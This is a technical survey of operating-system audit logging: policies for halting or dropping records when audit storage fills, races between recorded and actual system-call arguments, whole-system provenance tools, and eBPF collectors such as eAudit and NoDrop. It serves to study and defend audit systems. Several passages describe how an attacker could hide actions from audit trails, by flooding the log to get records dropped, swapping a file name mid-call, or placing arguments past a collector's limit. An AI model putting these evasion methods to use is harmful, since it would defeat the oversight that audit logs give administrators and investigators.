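Grubb (2026) announced version 4.2 on 23 July. Its main addition was TLS encryption for records sent to a log server. The sender and server must share a secret key in advance because the feature does not support certificates. The release contained about 170 changes, and Grubb estimated that 100 of them fixed problems found by code review and automated analysis. He urged distributions to add one fix to their older versions too, because without it a full audit backlog could put the kernel in a state that was hard to recover from.

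Version 4.2 also introduced a bug. The kernel limits a program's short name to 15 characters, and the new code rejected any submitted record with a longer name. A systemd program sent a 19-character name, so the package rejected its records. Version 4.2.1, released about a week later, shortens the name and keeps the record.

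## Halting or dropping records when audit fails

The fault in version 4.2 of the Linux audit package lost records by accident. Every audit subsystem also needs a plan for when its storage is full or programs produce records faster than it can save them. The subsystem can stop the machine, let programs continue unrecorded, or slow them down.

### Five responses to a full trail

The National Computer Security Center wanted systems to warn the operator well before the audit storage filled up. If the storage filled up anyway, its 1987 guide offered five responses:

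1. Tell the operator, then stop until someone restarts the machine.
2. Save new records temporarily on another device, with the same protection as the usual one.
3. Delay new work, or slow current work, to prevent actions that would need a record.
4. Stop until an administrator makes more space.
5. Stop recording, if the security administrator decides to.

Under a halt-on-audit-failure policy, the system stops when it can no longer record audit events. The Center accepted this policy but warned of "a severe threat of denial-of-service attacks". An attacker may need no special rights to force a halt. A program that opens files in a loop and produces 20,000 records a second, each 500 bytes long, will fill 100 GB of free space in less than three hours.

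The Center also required the system to record its response, unless the administrator's decision was built into the system and took effect automatically. In that case, the system might not record the decision, and an investigator could find an audit trail that ends without explanation.

### A full log on VMS

In August 1992, users of Digital's VMS argued about this policy in an online discussion group. Terry Poot had complained that, by default, a machine would not start once its audit log was full. An administrator normally has to start a machine before clearing its disk. Another participant, Leichter, blamed the Department of Defense. He thought a C2 system had to refuse to run when it could not write log entries, and had to meet the requirements as installed "out of the box".

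Miller (1992), in *How to boot VMS from a failed AUDIT writing*, replied that he had never seen a requirement about a system's state when installed. A rating applied to a specific combination of hardware, software and settings. Miller had worked on security with a user group for Unisys mainframes, which offered auditing at class B1. By default, the mainframes kept running without auditing if they could not write the audit trail, but a site could choose to have them stop instead.

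Miller had the better reading of the rules. The C2 text requires only that a system be able to record, and the Center's guide lists stopping the audit as an acceptable response. It also explains that audit features are meant to provide a capability, not to impose the criteria on users who may not want them.

Leichter also argued, independently of C2, that systems that are secure only when configured correctly are seldom configured correctly. A strict default protects a site whose administrator never looks at the audit settings. But that administrator is also unlikely to watch the free space, and may first learn of the policy when the machine will not start.

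### Defaults and stricter settings

| System | Default response | Other choices |
|---|---|---|
| SMF, buffers full | Issues a message and loses records until space returns | Halt |
| OpenVMS | Suspends processes that produce records, and deletes the oldest waiting records if memory runs out | Ignore new records or crash when memory runs out |
| Trusted Solaris | Suspends auditable actions | Drop records and count them, or shut down |
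| Digital UNIX | Saves records in another place, and shuts down when the last one is full | Pause auditing, overwrite the log, end auditing, or halt |
| Windows | Continues without the records | Halt |
| Linux kernel, backlog full | Makes the program wait for up to a minute, then drops the record with a warning | Drop the record silently, or panic |

The Windows setting is a registry value called `CrashOnAuditFail`. If an administrator turns it on, the machine stops when it cannot write to the security log. After a restart, only administrators can log in until one of them resets the value.

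According to Digital's *Administering the Audit Subsystem*, a Digital UNIX administrator can delay the choice between halting and losing records by listing other directories and machines to receive the audit trail. The directories should be on different disk partitions, since one full partition could otherwise block several of them.

Trusted Solaris was evaluated with its default setting, but SMF's default is looser than the setting preferred under US defence rules. STIG Viewer's *IBM z/OS NOBUFFS in SMFPRMxx must be properly set (Default is MSG)* (2026) covers the SMF parameter for full buffers, which can be set to `MSG` (the default, which only issues a message) or `HALT`. Under a parallel rule in STIG Viewer (2025), sites should choose `HALT` but may use `MSG` if availability is the overriding concern. These rules apply to the configuration of systems in use and are not conditions of certification.

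A site can also apply the two settings to different records. In an example from IBM's *Statements and parameters for SMFPRMxx*, SMF halts the system if the buffer for one important log stream fills up, but only issues a message for the others. A site could put RACF records in their own stream so that losing performance data wouldn't stop the mainframe. Watson & Walker warn that a program stuck in a loop can produce hundreds of thousands of records in a short time and overflow even a robust configuration. But they add that losing SMF data can cost a site revenue.

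Early warnings can prevent some of these failures. SMF warns by default when a quarter of its buffer space is in use. OpenVMS can set its threshold as a period of time, which it converts to disk space using the log's average growth rate. By default, it warns when the remaining space falls below two days' worth or 100 disk blocks, whichever is larger. Because the calculation uses the average rate, a sudden burst of records can still use up two days' space in minutes.

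### Suspending one process or stopping the machine

In January 2005, Mounir Bsaibes of IBM asked the linux-audit mailing list what Linux should do when the audit log was full or the kernel had no memory left for a record. Schaufler (2005), in *Handling disk full & No Kernel resources*, answered from what he described as 20 years' experience of C2-style audit on Unix. If the log was full, he wrote, the only reliable response was for the audit daemon to turn the machine off or put it in single-user mode, which only an administrator can use. If the kernel ran out of memory, he wrote, the system had to "die" and save a copy of its memory for later analysis.

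Schaufler rejected the milder idea of suspending only the processes that produced audit records, because too many other processes depended on them. For example, `inetd`, which starts network services when requests arrive, had to be audited, but suspending it would stop services that had nothing to do with the full log. Suspending the X server would freeze the screen, making it hard for an administrator to free disk space.

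OpenVMS, the later name for VMS, nevertheless suspends individual processes. HP's *Managing the Auditing Subsystem* describes three stages:

| Records waiting in memory | Processes that OpenVMS suspends |
|---|---|
| 100 | Those with at least five records waiting |
| 200 | Those with at least two records waiting |
| 300 | Those with any record waiting |

A process resumes when all its records are on disk. The process flooding the audit trail is therefore delayed first, and other users may not notice.

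HP's design deals with Schaufler's objection by exempting real-time processes and certain critical ones from suspension, and administrators can exempt others. But the exempt processes can still produce enough records to use up the audit server's memory, and the server then deletes the oldest records by default. HP also tells administrators that if many processes stop "for no apparent reason", the audit disk is probably full, which is the kind of confusion Schaufler expected. Process suspension works best when the manufacturer knows which processes the system needs, and that is harder to know on Linux, where a site may combine services from many suppliers.

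Oracle's manual for Trusted Solaris describes single-user mode as a necessary part of halting an affected workstation, but calls it "not a secure practice". Schaufler's answer prevents ordinary users from acting unrecorded, but the administrator who clears the disk may therefore work with fewer controls than usual.

Bsaibes (2005), in *Handling disk full & No Kernel resources*, liked the idea of single-user mode because nobody could rely on an administrator to act on a warning. He pointed out that Linux already had an option to panic when it lost audit records. A panic stops the kernel at once, without an orderly shutdown.

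### A minute for every audited action

Linux had also begun to slow programs down by making them wait for space in the audit backlog. On 20 June 2005, Woodhouse proposed in */var/log/messages* that more of the code that creates audit records should wait this way. Nine days later, Debora Velarde reported that a test machine had hung. Its backlog limit was 256 records, 258 were waiting, and the kernel had already lost 58.

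Woodhouse (2005), in *audit_backlog_limit messages*, explained that a machine was still running, but every auditable action was waiting a minute for space in the audit backlog. The audit daemon also seemed to be under audit. If so, it would have added to the backlog while trying to clear it, and might have had to wait for space that only it could free.

Woodhouse's correction, *AUDIT: Stop waiting for backlog after audit_panic() happens*, applied the one-minute limit to a program's total wait. The kernel had been restarting the limit each time a record left the queue, so a program could wait much longer. The correction also stopped the kernel from making programs wait once it had lost a record, since the audit trail already had a gap and further delay could stall the whole system.

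Waiting on the audit queue later caused other failures. Nesterov fixed a bug in which a program with a pending signal (a notice from the kernel or another process) could not sleep, so it checked the queue repeatedly. On a machine with one processor, this could keep the audit daemon from running to empty the queue, and a customer had reported a hang.

Briggs let administrators change the waiting time so that a blocked daemon need not block everything else. Moore later removed Woodhouse's rule against waiting after a loss, so in the current kernel each attempt to create a record can again wait for up to a minute, except that the daemon never has to wait.

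In 2020 Max Englander added a counter for the total time that programs spend waiting for space in the audit backlog. It helps administrators tell whether audit is slowing a machine, which they can't judge from the slowness alone because a backlog can fill often and still empty quickly. If the total rises, they can enlarge the backlog or record fewer events.

### A backlog that fills in one second

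Suppose a Linux server has a backlog limit of 8,192 records. Its programs produce 20,000 records a second, and the daemon takes 12,000. The backlog fills in

8,192 ÷ (20,000 − 12,000) = 1.02 seconds.

If the audit queue grew by 8,000 records per second, it would reach the kernel's built-in limit of 64 in 8 milliseconds. With a limit of 65,536, it would fill in about 8 seconds. A larger queue can absorb a short burst, but it will still fill if the overload continues.

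In the current version of Faith's *audit.c*, the kernel first makes a program wait, whichever failure mode the administrator has chosen. Waiting programs continue one by one as the daemon takes records, so they produce only 12,000 records a second. The kernel applies the failure mode if a program has waited the full time, the administrator has set the waiting time to zero, or the code that needs the record is not allowed to sleep.

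The table shows the result if the programs have 200,000 records' worth of work, which would normally take them ten seconds.

| Setting | Records lost | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting allowed | None, if all the code can wait | Takes about 16 seconds |
| No waiting, silent mode | 71,808 | Takes 10 seconds |
| No waiting, print mode | 71,808 | Takes 10 seconds, with warnings in the system log |
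| No waiting, panic mode | The first that does not fit, and probably the 8,192 in the queue | Stops after about one second |

Panic mode can therefore lose the records from the last 0.4 seconds before the machine stopped, which may be the ones an investigator most wants. The copy of the system's memory that Schaufler demands would preserve them, if the machine saved it successfully.

Silent and print modes differ little when the backlog is full. The kernel stops before building the audit record, so print mode can only log a warning. Unless the site has also limited the rate of audit records, silent mode also logs the size of the backlog and the number of lost records, leaving out only the line that gives the reason. ManKier's *audit_set_failure*, a copy of the Linux manual page, instead describes silent mode as reporting nothing and print mode as writing the audit record to the system log.

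Even in panic mode, if no daemon is connected and the machine started without the option `audit=1`, the kernel tries to copy each record to the system log and then discards it. It does not count the record as lost or apply the failure mode. An intruder with root access could therefore stop the daemon on such a machine without causing a panic.

*What constitutes -f failure?* (Grubb, 2013) explains that the kernel's failure mode covers only errors in the kernel, while the audit daemon's configuration file covers errors in user space, such as a full disk. The options for a full disk include ignoring it, deleting the oldest logs, suspending recording, entering single-user mode and halting. An administrator who sets the kernel to panic but the daemon to ignore a full disk has not configured the system to halt when auditing fails.

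### One lost record and 126 million

In April 2012, a server set to panic when auditing failed had been running for a day and a half when its audit backlog reached 16,385 records, one more than the limit. According to Red Hat's support case *System crashed with the message "Kernel panic"*, the kernel stopped the machine after losing a single record. The program running at the time was `find`, an ordinary tool for searching directories.

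The other machine kept running but lost 126,533,574 records with a backlog limit of 65,536, according to its log in Red Hat's *'kernel: audit: backlog limit exceeded' messages in /var/log/messages*. At the 20,000 records a second in the earlier example, it would take about 1 hour and 45 minutes to generate that many records.

The server that panicked was unavailable to everyone who needed it, but nobody could use it unrecorded afterwards. If the audit rules covered the payroll file and the trail on disk has no record of the clerk rlee opening it, she almost certainly did not, unless she opened it in the last moments before the panic. On the other machine, which dropped records and kept running, the surviving records would still be good evidence of the actions they describe, but a missing record would prove almost nothing about whether she opened the file.

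### Who bears the cost

Halting therefore makes sense where an unrecorded action could do more harm than an outage. Tenable's *CIS Red Hat EL8 Server v3.0.0 L2* takes this position for high-security systems. Datadog's *Configure auditd admin_space_left Action on Low Disk Space* recommends single-user mode, but accepts that for some systems availability matters more than logging every action. A payroll server can probably be down for an hour on most days of the month, but a hospital's medication system may not be able to stop at all, and an outage there could affect patients who had no say in the audit policy.

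Dropping records shifts the harm to victims of misuse and to employees who need the trail to clear themselves, and they may not learn of it for years. A count of lost records helps because an investigator can at least see that the trail is incomplete, though not whose actions are missing. The Linux counter returns to zero when the machine restarts, so a site has to save its value regularly.

An intruder can exploit this policy. If the kernel does not make programs wait, and losses fall evenly on all records, the share lost is

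1 − (records taken ÷ records produced).

If the system produces 20,000 records a second and only 12,000 are taken, a given record has a 40 per cent chance of being lost. An intruder who can raise production to 240,000 a second raises that chance to 95 per cent. The flood will leave many records of its own, but the record of the intruder's most important action may be lost.

If the kernel makes programs wait instead, the same flood slows the machine but hides nothing. Everyone who uses audited operations may be delayed, although OpenVMS puts most of the delay on the process responsible. For a short overload, slowing is the best of the three policies, since a six-second delay harms few people and the trail stays complete. It does not help when a disk has failed or a daemon never recovers, because waiting will not free any space. A site still has to decide in advance whether the machine should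 then stop or continue without a trail.

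## Where the record differs from what the system did

An audit trail that has lost no records can still be wrong. For example, it might show that the clerk rlee's payroll program opened `/srv/payroll/march` at 09:14 when the kernel opened the April file. This can happen without anyone altering the record, if the recorder accurately saves the file name it reads but the name changes before the kernel reads it.

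### Names that change during a system call

A program passes simple values, such as numbers, to the kernel in processor registers, and the kernel saves them as the system call begins. A file name does not fit in a register, so the program leaves it in its own memory and passes the address. The kernel fetches the name only when it needs it. A recorder that fetches the name separately can therefore save a different one:

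1. One thread of the payroll program asks the kernel to open the file whose name is at a certain address. The name there is `/srv/payroll/march`.
2. A recorder at the start of the system call reads the name and saves it.
3. A second thread, which shares the same memory, writes `/srv/payroll/april` at that address.
4. The kernel reads the name and opens the April file.

An ordinary bug can make the record differ from what the system did, since threads that share memory sometimes overwrite each other's data. Recording the arguments at the end of the system call does not help, because the program may have reused the memory by then. LAuS copied arguments separately, so its records had this weakness in theory.

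A name can also stay the same but lead to a different file. Suppose `/srv/payroll/current` is a symbolic link, a file that redirects programs to another path, and a month-end script switches it from March to April. If the recorder follows the link just before the switch and the kernel follows it just after, the record will show the wrong month. Renaming a directory can have the same effect on a relative path. On Linux, threads can share a current directory, so one thread can change where a relative path leads just after another has passed that path to the kernel.

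*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes such mismatches in security tools that intercept system calls. Garfinkel's own tool, Janus, checked each sensitive call from an untrusted program against a list of rules, then allowed or refused it. If Janus misread a call, it could allow something the rules prohibited. Garfinkel points out that tools that only observe are in some ways more limited because, unlike Janus, they cannot refuse a call that would be hard to interpret. An attacker can also cause these mismatches deliberately.

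### File descriptors and missing history

An investigator can interpret a record of a read from file descriptor 3 only with the records of the call that opened it and of every later call that could have made 3 refer to something else.

Janus kept this history itself. When a program created a network connection, Janus recorded its type, for example that descriptor 6 used UDP and descriptor 7 used TCP. If the program then closed 7 and used `dup2` to make 7 a copy of 6, Janus still listed 7 as TCP, although it now used UDP. Experienced Unix programmers had written this code and several other people had reviewed it, but nobody noticed the error until a rewrite several years later. Garfinkel's solution was to query the kernel for the current type.

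Audit records can still be incomplete. In *Minding the Gap*, Kimm, Mishra and Sekar (2026) examined a large public dataset derived from Linux audit records in a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, and could not identify about 159,000 files and 11,600 processes. One common reason is that recording starts after a program has opened a file, so the trail contains the reads and writes but not the file's name.

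Another 2.85 million files, over three-quarters of the total, had no recorded use after a program opened them. About 90 per cent of these were pipes, which carry data from one process to another. Programs rarely open a pipe without using it, so the software that processed the records probably lost track of duplicated descriptors. These figures depend on both the audit records and that software, and do not show how much each contributed.

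Reused names can also make unrelated programs appear connected. If rlee's program writes to a terminal called `/dev/pts/4` and, after she logs out, another user's program reads from a terminal with the same name, software may infer that data passed between the two programs. Kimm and colleagues found about 4 billion possible paths through terminals and similar devices in the dataset.

### Copying the name once

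The remedy for a changing argument is to copy it into kernel memory once and use that copy for both the action and the record. Janus did this with a small kernel module that copied the name to a buffer the program could not change, then altered the address passed to the system call so that the kernel would read the name from there too.

This took about a quarter of the module's code, which was under 2,000 lines. It also introduced a risk. The kernel normally takes a program's arguments only from that program's memory, but Janus had to relax this rule, so if the module failed to replace an address, the program might gain access to kernel memory. Some arguments contain further addresses, which need the same treatment. OpenBSD lists timing problems with such "pointers to pointers" among the faults of Systrace, a similar tool.

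Faith's framework avoids the extra copy by keeping the one that the kernel makes in its own routine, `getname`. When Abbey, the Snare contributor, asked what the framework offered over LAuS, Smalley (2004) of the National Security Agency replied in *Auditing* that it had lower overhead, was less complex, and reduced the risk of races "introduced by separate copying". The framework required a more invasive change to the kernel, but the kernel's maintainers had already accepted that change.

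When kmoss opened the March file, the name `march` in the PATH record came from this copy.

### Identifying the file after the lookup

Even with a reliable copy of the name, the recorder can handle the switched link only by identifying the file after the kernel has followed the name to it. Smalley describes how Faith's framework does this in another kernel routine, `path_lookup`, by collecting the device and inode number there without a second lookup. If the month-end script switches the link before the lookup, the record still contains the name `current`, but with the April file's inode number.

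A recorder should not resolve path names itself. Janus originally worked out full path names in user space and got some of them wrong. Two processes can have different root directories, for example, so the same path can lead to different files. Garfinkel changed Janus to call the kernel's own routine on behalf of the process it was monitoring, which also removed several hundred lines of code.

After someone deletes a file, the file system may give its inode number to a new one, so the device and inode numbers in an old record may now identify an unrelated file. To address this, Kimm and colleagues' system, Improv, derives an identifier from details such as the device, the inode number and a generation count that distinguishes successive uses of the same inode. Improv obtains the identifier from the kernel at each system call, so duplicated descriptors no longer matter. It also queries the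 running system for missing details before it writes the log. Kimm and colleagues report 2.4 per cent more overhead than eAudit, the tool they extended.

### Recording at the access decision

Garfinkel also questioned whether the system-call boundary was still the best place to intercept a program's requests. He pointed to the Linux Security Modules (LSM) hooks, then in development, where SELinux now makes its decisions. A hook normally receives the file the kernel has already found, so a recorder there doesn't have to read the program's memory or look up the file itself. The single routine that Margulies designed for Multics followed a similar principle.

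However, each possible recording point misses something. SUSE's objection still applies, since one request may involve several checks and the operation can fail after all of them succeed.

| Recording point | What the recorder can obtain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the system call | The call's number and register values | A separately copied name may differ from the one the kernel uses |
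| Name lookup | The kernel's copy of the name, and the device and inode | No name if the call fails before the lookup |
| Security hook | The object and the kind of access requested | The operation may still fail |
| End of the system call | The outcome | Names in the program's memory may have changed |

Linux combines data from several of these points, so one event can include the names and inode numbers from the lookup, SELinux's decision from a hook, and the outcome from the end of the call.

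### Activity that needs few system calls

These remedies make each record more accurate, but they do not cover what a program does between system calls. Once a program has mapped a file into memory, it can read and change the contents with ordinary processor instructions. If rlee's program maps the overtime file and changes 40 claims, the trail may contain one record of the mapping and none of the changes. Two processes that share memory can exchange data in the same way.

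Programs can use io_uring to queue requests that the kernel may carry out later, and the record of the system call that submits them does not describe each operation. *Add LSM access controls and auditing to io_uring* (Moore, 2021) proposed a separate audit record for these operations. Kernel developers can exempt individual operations, but Moore warned them to take great care not to exempt any that matter for security.

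Moore's sample record gives the process, its account numbers and an operation number, 19, which means closing a file. It doesn't identify the file or include the login identity. An earlier version by Moore included the login identity. When he removed it, a reviewer objected in *audit,io_uring,io-wq*. The reviewer recalled a concern about shared queues and mistaken attribution, and argued for keeping all the identity fields together. Without the login identity, a record of kmoss working as root shows only root's account number. An investigator has to use the process number to find an earlier record that identifies him.

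Long-running processes are harder still. Suppose a payroll service reads 500 employees' files in turn and writes a payslip after each. The system-call records are accurate, but they do not show which data the service used for which payslip. An investigator who assumes that each payslip may depend on every file the service has read so far gets

1 + 2 + … + 500 = 125,250 possible connections,

of which only 500, or 0.4 per cent, are real. Software can reduce this by dividing the service's work into units, one for each request, but it must first determine where each unit begins and ends.

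### Whole-system provenance

Data provenance is a record of where data came from and what changed it. Whole-system provenance is a graph of all the processes, files, network connections and other objects that the kernel manages. If rlee's program reads the March payroll file and writes `summary`, the graph links `summary` to the program and the program to the payroll file. An investigator can then trace `summary` back to its source without knowing the source in advance.

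Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues (2012), in *Hi-Fi*, built a provenance system on the LSM hooks. Bates, Tian and colleagues (2015), in *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, followed it with Linux Provenance Modules (LPM). LPM adds more than 170 hooks, each placed directly after an LSM hook, so that it records only operations the security module has allowed. Bates and colleagues argue that LPM's coverage is complete because researchers have verified that an LSM hook precedes every sensitive operation. That coverage includes operations the kernel checks, but not a program's later changes to memory it has already mapped.

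Because of this placement, LPM cannot record refused requests. Bates and colleagues consider these a different kind of information, because no data moved, and leave them to SELinux's log. An administrator who wants to know who tried to open the payroll file therefore needs both logs. LPM also refuses any operation it cannot record, which is a form of halt on audit failure, so someone who exhausts LPM's resources can stop the machine.

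*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2017) describes CamFlow, a later system that uses the LSM hooks directly. CamFlow adds a new version of a process or file to the graph each time data flows into it. If rlee's program writes `summary` and later reads the April file, the graph therefore does not suggest that April's data reached `summary`.

Earlier systems recorded that a process had attached shared memory, but could miss the data that passed through it. CamFlow assumes that anything a process receives may also flow into its shared memory, and that anything it sends may have come from there. This reduces the risk of missing a real flow, but it also adds flows to the record that never happened.

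### The cost of recording flows

The table gives the slowdown each team measured with full recording. The teams used different machines and kernels, so the columns do not show which system is faster.

| Test | LPM | CamFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 2.7% | 2% |
| Simulated e-mail server | 7.5% | 11% |
| Apache web server | Not reported | 12% |
| Redis database, slowest of five operations | Not reported | 22% |
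| Opening and closing a file | 42% | 80% |
| Requesting a file's details | 78% | 100% |

The last two rows are for single system calls that take a few microseconds at most, so even a small delay is a large percentage of the call's time. Bates and colleagues also report a 4.8 per cent slowdown for a biological-sequence test, but their times of 376 and 390 seconds give 3.7 per cent.

Storage is a greater burden. With LPM, one kernel compilation of about ten minutes produced 3.7 GB of raw data. At that rate a machine would produce about 520 GB a day, although few machines compile continuously. Compression reduced the 3.7 GB to 450 MB, but investigators could not search the compressed data efficiently. A searchable graph took 1.6 GB of memory, and the largest query on it, about a file with 17,696 ancestors, took 21 milliseconds.

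CamFlow lets a site record less. Leaving out directories and permission checks reduced the data from one simple web download by 20 per cent, from 12.45 to 9.98 kB. Pasquier and colleagues warn that the right selection depends on what the site wants to find out. A site must record every flow out of a payroll file to trace where its data went, and every flow into the file to check whether it is trustworthy.

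Maintenance has also limited these systems. LPM changed 74 existing kernel files, and an older system, PASS, changed 87. Two members of the CamFlow team had worked on those projects and concluded that neither was maintainable. CamFlow changed only nine files, and the team updated it for several kernel releases with a few hours' work.

### The semantic gap

The semantic gap is the difference between what a low-level record shows and what someone did or meant. Provenance narrows this gap for questions about how data moved. Bates and colleagues created a file of made-up social security numbers that a pattern-searching tool could detect. After they compressed the file, the tool missed it, but LPM's graph still connected the compressed copy to the original.

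The graph is less reliable about what happened inside a program. When the image tool `mogrify` converts several pictures in one run, LPM has to treat every new picture as one that may depend on every original. It treats copying and pasting similarly, so text that rlee pastes into a letter appears to depend on every file that was open for reading.

The application can supply the missing detail. Bates and colleagues modified `mogrify` to report which original produced each new picture. CamFlow accepts existing log files, so a web server's log entry for a request can appear in the graph beside the process that handled it. As with any application log, though, an attacker who controls the program can send false reports. LPM checks that the program's file matches a known version when the program starts, but this check cannot detect an attacker who takes control later.

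Intent is even harder to determine from the audit record. If rlee copies the March payroll file to a portable drive, the kernel records the same reads and writes whether she is making a backup that her manager requested or stealing the data. The manager's request, if anyone wrote it down, is probably in an e-mail, and even a complete graph would not show whether rlee was acting on it.

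## eBPF telemetry and the loss of records under load

CamFlow changed only nine kernel files, but a company that runs its distribution's standard kernel still has to build a new kernel to install it. eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small verified programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur, does not require a new kernel. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to capture provenance data. Security products also use it for telemetry, a continuous stream of events sent elsewhere for monitoring. But an eBPF program cannot make other programs wait, so when it produces records faster than the receiving program reads them, it has to drop some.

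### From a verified program to an agent

Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024), in *eAudit*, built an eBPF collector and explain the parts that such tools share. Suppose a site wants a record whenever someone opens a file in `/srv/payroll`:

1. The collector's developers write a short program in a restricted form of C, and a compiler turns it into eBPF instructions. The collector's agent, a privileged program in user space, asks the kernel to load them.
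2. The kernel's verifier checks that the program uses memory safely and always finishes. If it passes, the kernel translates it into the processor's own instructions.
3. The agent attaches the program to a kernel hook. This can be a security hook or a tracepoint, a place that kernel developers provide for observation, such as the start or end of a system call.
4. When the clerk rlee opens the March file, the kernel reaches the hook and runs the program. The program reads the details and can compare them with values in a map, a table that keeps its contents between runs. If the site doesn't want this event, the program stops here.
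5. Otherwise it copies a record into a ring buffer, an area of memory that the kernel fills and the agent empties.
6. The kernel wakes the agent, which stores the record, forwards it or compares it with detection rules.

Linux audit handles most of these steps differently.

| Step | eBPF collector | Linux audit |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the recorder | The agent loads it into the running kernel | Developers build it into the kernel |
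| Choosing events | A small program with its own logic | Rules that compare fixed fields |
| Collecting details | At the hooks the developers chose | At several points in the call, in one audit context |
| Passing records on | Usually binary data in a ring buffer | Text through a netlink socket |
| Buffer full | The program drops the record | The kernel can make the audited program wait |
| Agent or daemon stops | The kernel normally removes the program | The kernel keeps its rules and copies records to the system log |

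The verifier keeps a faulty collector from crashing the kernel, but it does not check that the collector records the right thing. Its limits can also make records less complete. An eBPF program has only 512 bytes of stack, while a Linux path can be 4,096 bytes long, so developers have to store long paths in a map. Sekar and colleagues' collector, eAudit, records at most 32 arguments when a program starts because the verifier rejected attempts to record more. An intruder could therefore keep a revealing argument out of the record by placing it after the first 32.

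The choice of hook also affects whether records are accurate. eAudit uses only tracepoints at the start and end of system calls, because some distributions, including Ubuntu, did not enable eBPF on security hooks by default. At those points it has to copy a file name from the program's memory, and if another thread changes the name before the kernel reads it, eAudit can record March when the kernel opens April. Faith's framework was designed to avoid this fault. *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* attaches eBPF programs to the security hooks, where the kernel has already found the file. That design extended eBPF itself, though, so a collector built on it needed a modified kernel.

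### Falco, Tracee and Tetragon

Falco, Tracee and Tetragon are open-source tools that observe system calls and other kernel activity on an ordinary Linux server. They differ in what they do with an event.

Falco raises an alert when an event matches a rule, for example when someone starts a shell in a container that should only run a web server. It does not block the action, but a site can connect its alerts to another tool that responds. Falco shares its capture software with Sysdig, a general tool for inspecting system activity.

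Tracee is also mainly a detection tool. Its rules flag suspicious behaviour and attempts to evade monitoring, and it can log any system calls that the site specifies.

A site specifies which kernel functions or tracepoints to watch, and Tetragon can report a match, kill the process or, on kernels that support it, make the call fail. The kill may come too late to stop the call that triggered it, so a program could still write its data before it dies. Writing the specifications also requires some knowledge of the kernel. Sekar and colleagues had to give low-level type information for each argument. They also found no way to log the list of arguments passed to a new program.

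eBPF tools are better suited to containers than Linux audit is. An eBPF program can read the kernel's identifier for the group of processes that make up a container, and the agent can look up the container's name through the container service. An investigator can then see which container opened `/srv/payroll/march`. The name is only as reliable as the container service, and a very short-lived container may disappear before the lookup.

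### One process that starves the others

Most collectors, with or without eBPF, use one agent for the whole machine. In *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a single process, which they call a "super producer", keeps that agent busy. A super producer needs no special privileges, and an attacker may not have to break into it, since a flood of requests can turn an ordinary web application into one.

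One study tested Sysdig, Linux audit and LTTng, a Linux tracing tool, on machines with between 1 and 32 processor cores. A script started one process per core, and each process repeatedly wrote data for 30 seconds. At full speed on one core, Sysdig lost about a third of the events and LTTng lost none. On 32 cores, Sysdig lost more than 98 per cent and LTTng lost between 60 and 72 per cent. Linux audit lost nearly all events once the script reached 1 per cent of its top speed.

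The team then tried to hide an attack. One server ran a social network and a separate website with a flaw that let visitors run commands. Twenty simulated visitors kept the social network busy for several minutes, and the attacker then used the flaw to open a connection from the other site. Sysdig and Linux audit recorded nothing about that connection in all 120 attempts, and LTTng recorded nothing in 107 of 120. Putting the two applications in separate control groups, which limit each one's share of processor time, barely helped. Sysdig still missed the connection 115 times, because the social network stayed within its own limit while filling a buffer that both applications shared.

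Larger buffers did not solve the problem either. With the largest buffers the machines could support, 768 MB per core for Sysdig and LTTng, Sysdig lost 88 per cent of records on a 32-core physical machine, LTTng lost 52 per cent and Linux audit lost 99 per cent. The larger buffers also made the programs under test produce events 35 per cent more slowly than they did with 8 MB buffers.

A collector can avoid losing records by taking more processor time or making programs wait, but then a busy process slows other programs. With the two applications again in separate control groups, a version of Sysdig that blocked programs when their buffer was full cut the other website's performance by as much as 83.7 per cent. The attacker no longer hid anything but could nearly stop a site that the control groups were supposed to isolate.

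### NoDrop and the cost of one's own records

Jiang and colleagues argue that each process should use its own resources to log its records. Their collector, NoDrop, is a kernel module that gives every thread a separate buffer. When the buffer fills up or the thread exits, the kernel pauses the thread and runs log-writing code in that thread's memory, using its share of processor time, before letting it continue. A process that produces a million records therefore slows itself down and cannot displace other processes' records.

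OpenVMS applied a similar principle when it suspended the processes with the most records waiting. NoDrop applies it more precisely by making a busy thread process its own records instead of suspending it.

In the tests, NoDrop lost no events and the hidden attack failed all 120 times. Across eight hardware configurations, it slowed applications by an average of 6.58 per cent compared with an unmonitored system, slightly less than Sysdig did. In one of the worse cases, a simulated mail server running alongside a busy process on a 32-core machine slowed by 33.5 per cent with NoDrop and by 6.4 per cent with Sysdig, which could use a spare core.

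NoDrop also puts trusted code in the memory of the program it is recording. It hides that code at a random address, gives it separate working memory and uses a processor feature called protection keys to keep the program out. The code briefly runs with more privileges than the program has, so a flaw in these defences could be worse than a lost record. Because a thread writes its records only when its buffer is full, a thread that produces few records could hold important ones in memory for a long time.

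### eAudit's smaller records and larger batches

eAudit keeps the single agent but makes each record much cheaper to deliver. Sekar and colleagues first measured existing collectors while recording 80 kinds of system call, including every read and write. Their tests included a simulated mail server and a shell script that repeatedly started a small program. CamFlow lost about two-thirds of the events they counted on the mail server, and Sysdig kept everything only after they had slowed the tests about threefold. Linux audit lost nothing, but the script took about five times as long and the mail server eight times.

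This looks incompatible with the near-total loss that Jiang and colleagues found for Linux audit. The discrepancy is probably due to different waiting times for space in the audit backlog, so results for "auditd" are hard to interpret without its settings.

eAudit's first economy is in the size of its records. It uses one byte for the type of event and shortens the time and most numbers, so an average mail-server record takes 17 bytes, compared with 175 for Sysdig and 850 for Linux audit. The earlier example server, with 864 million records a day, would need about 15 GB a day at that size instead of 432 GB.

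The second economy is batching. Each processor core collects *p* records in a small cache before sending them to the ring buffer as one message, and the kernel wakes the agent only after every *w* messages. If *t*q is the time to queue a message and *t*s the time to wake the agent, the buffering cost per record is

(*t*q + *t*s/*w*) ÷ *p*.

On the 12-core test machine, *t*q was about 0.8 microseconds and *t*s about 2.9. Without batching, each record would take 3.7 microseconds, which would limit the agent to about 270,000 records a second. With eAudit's defaults of *p* = 100 and *w* = 8, the time per record falls to about 0.012 microseconds.

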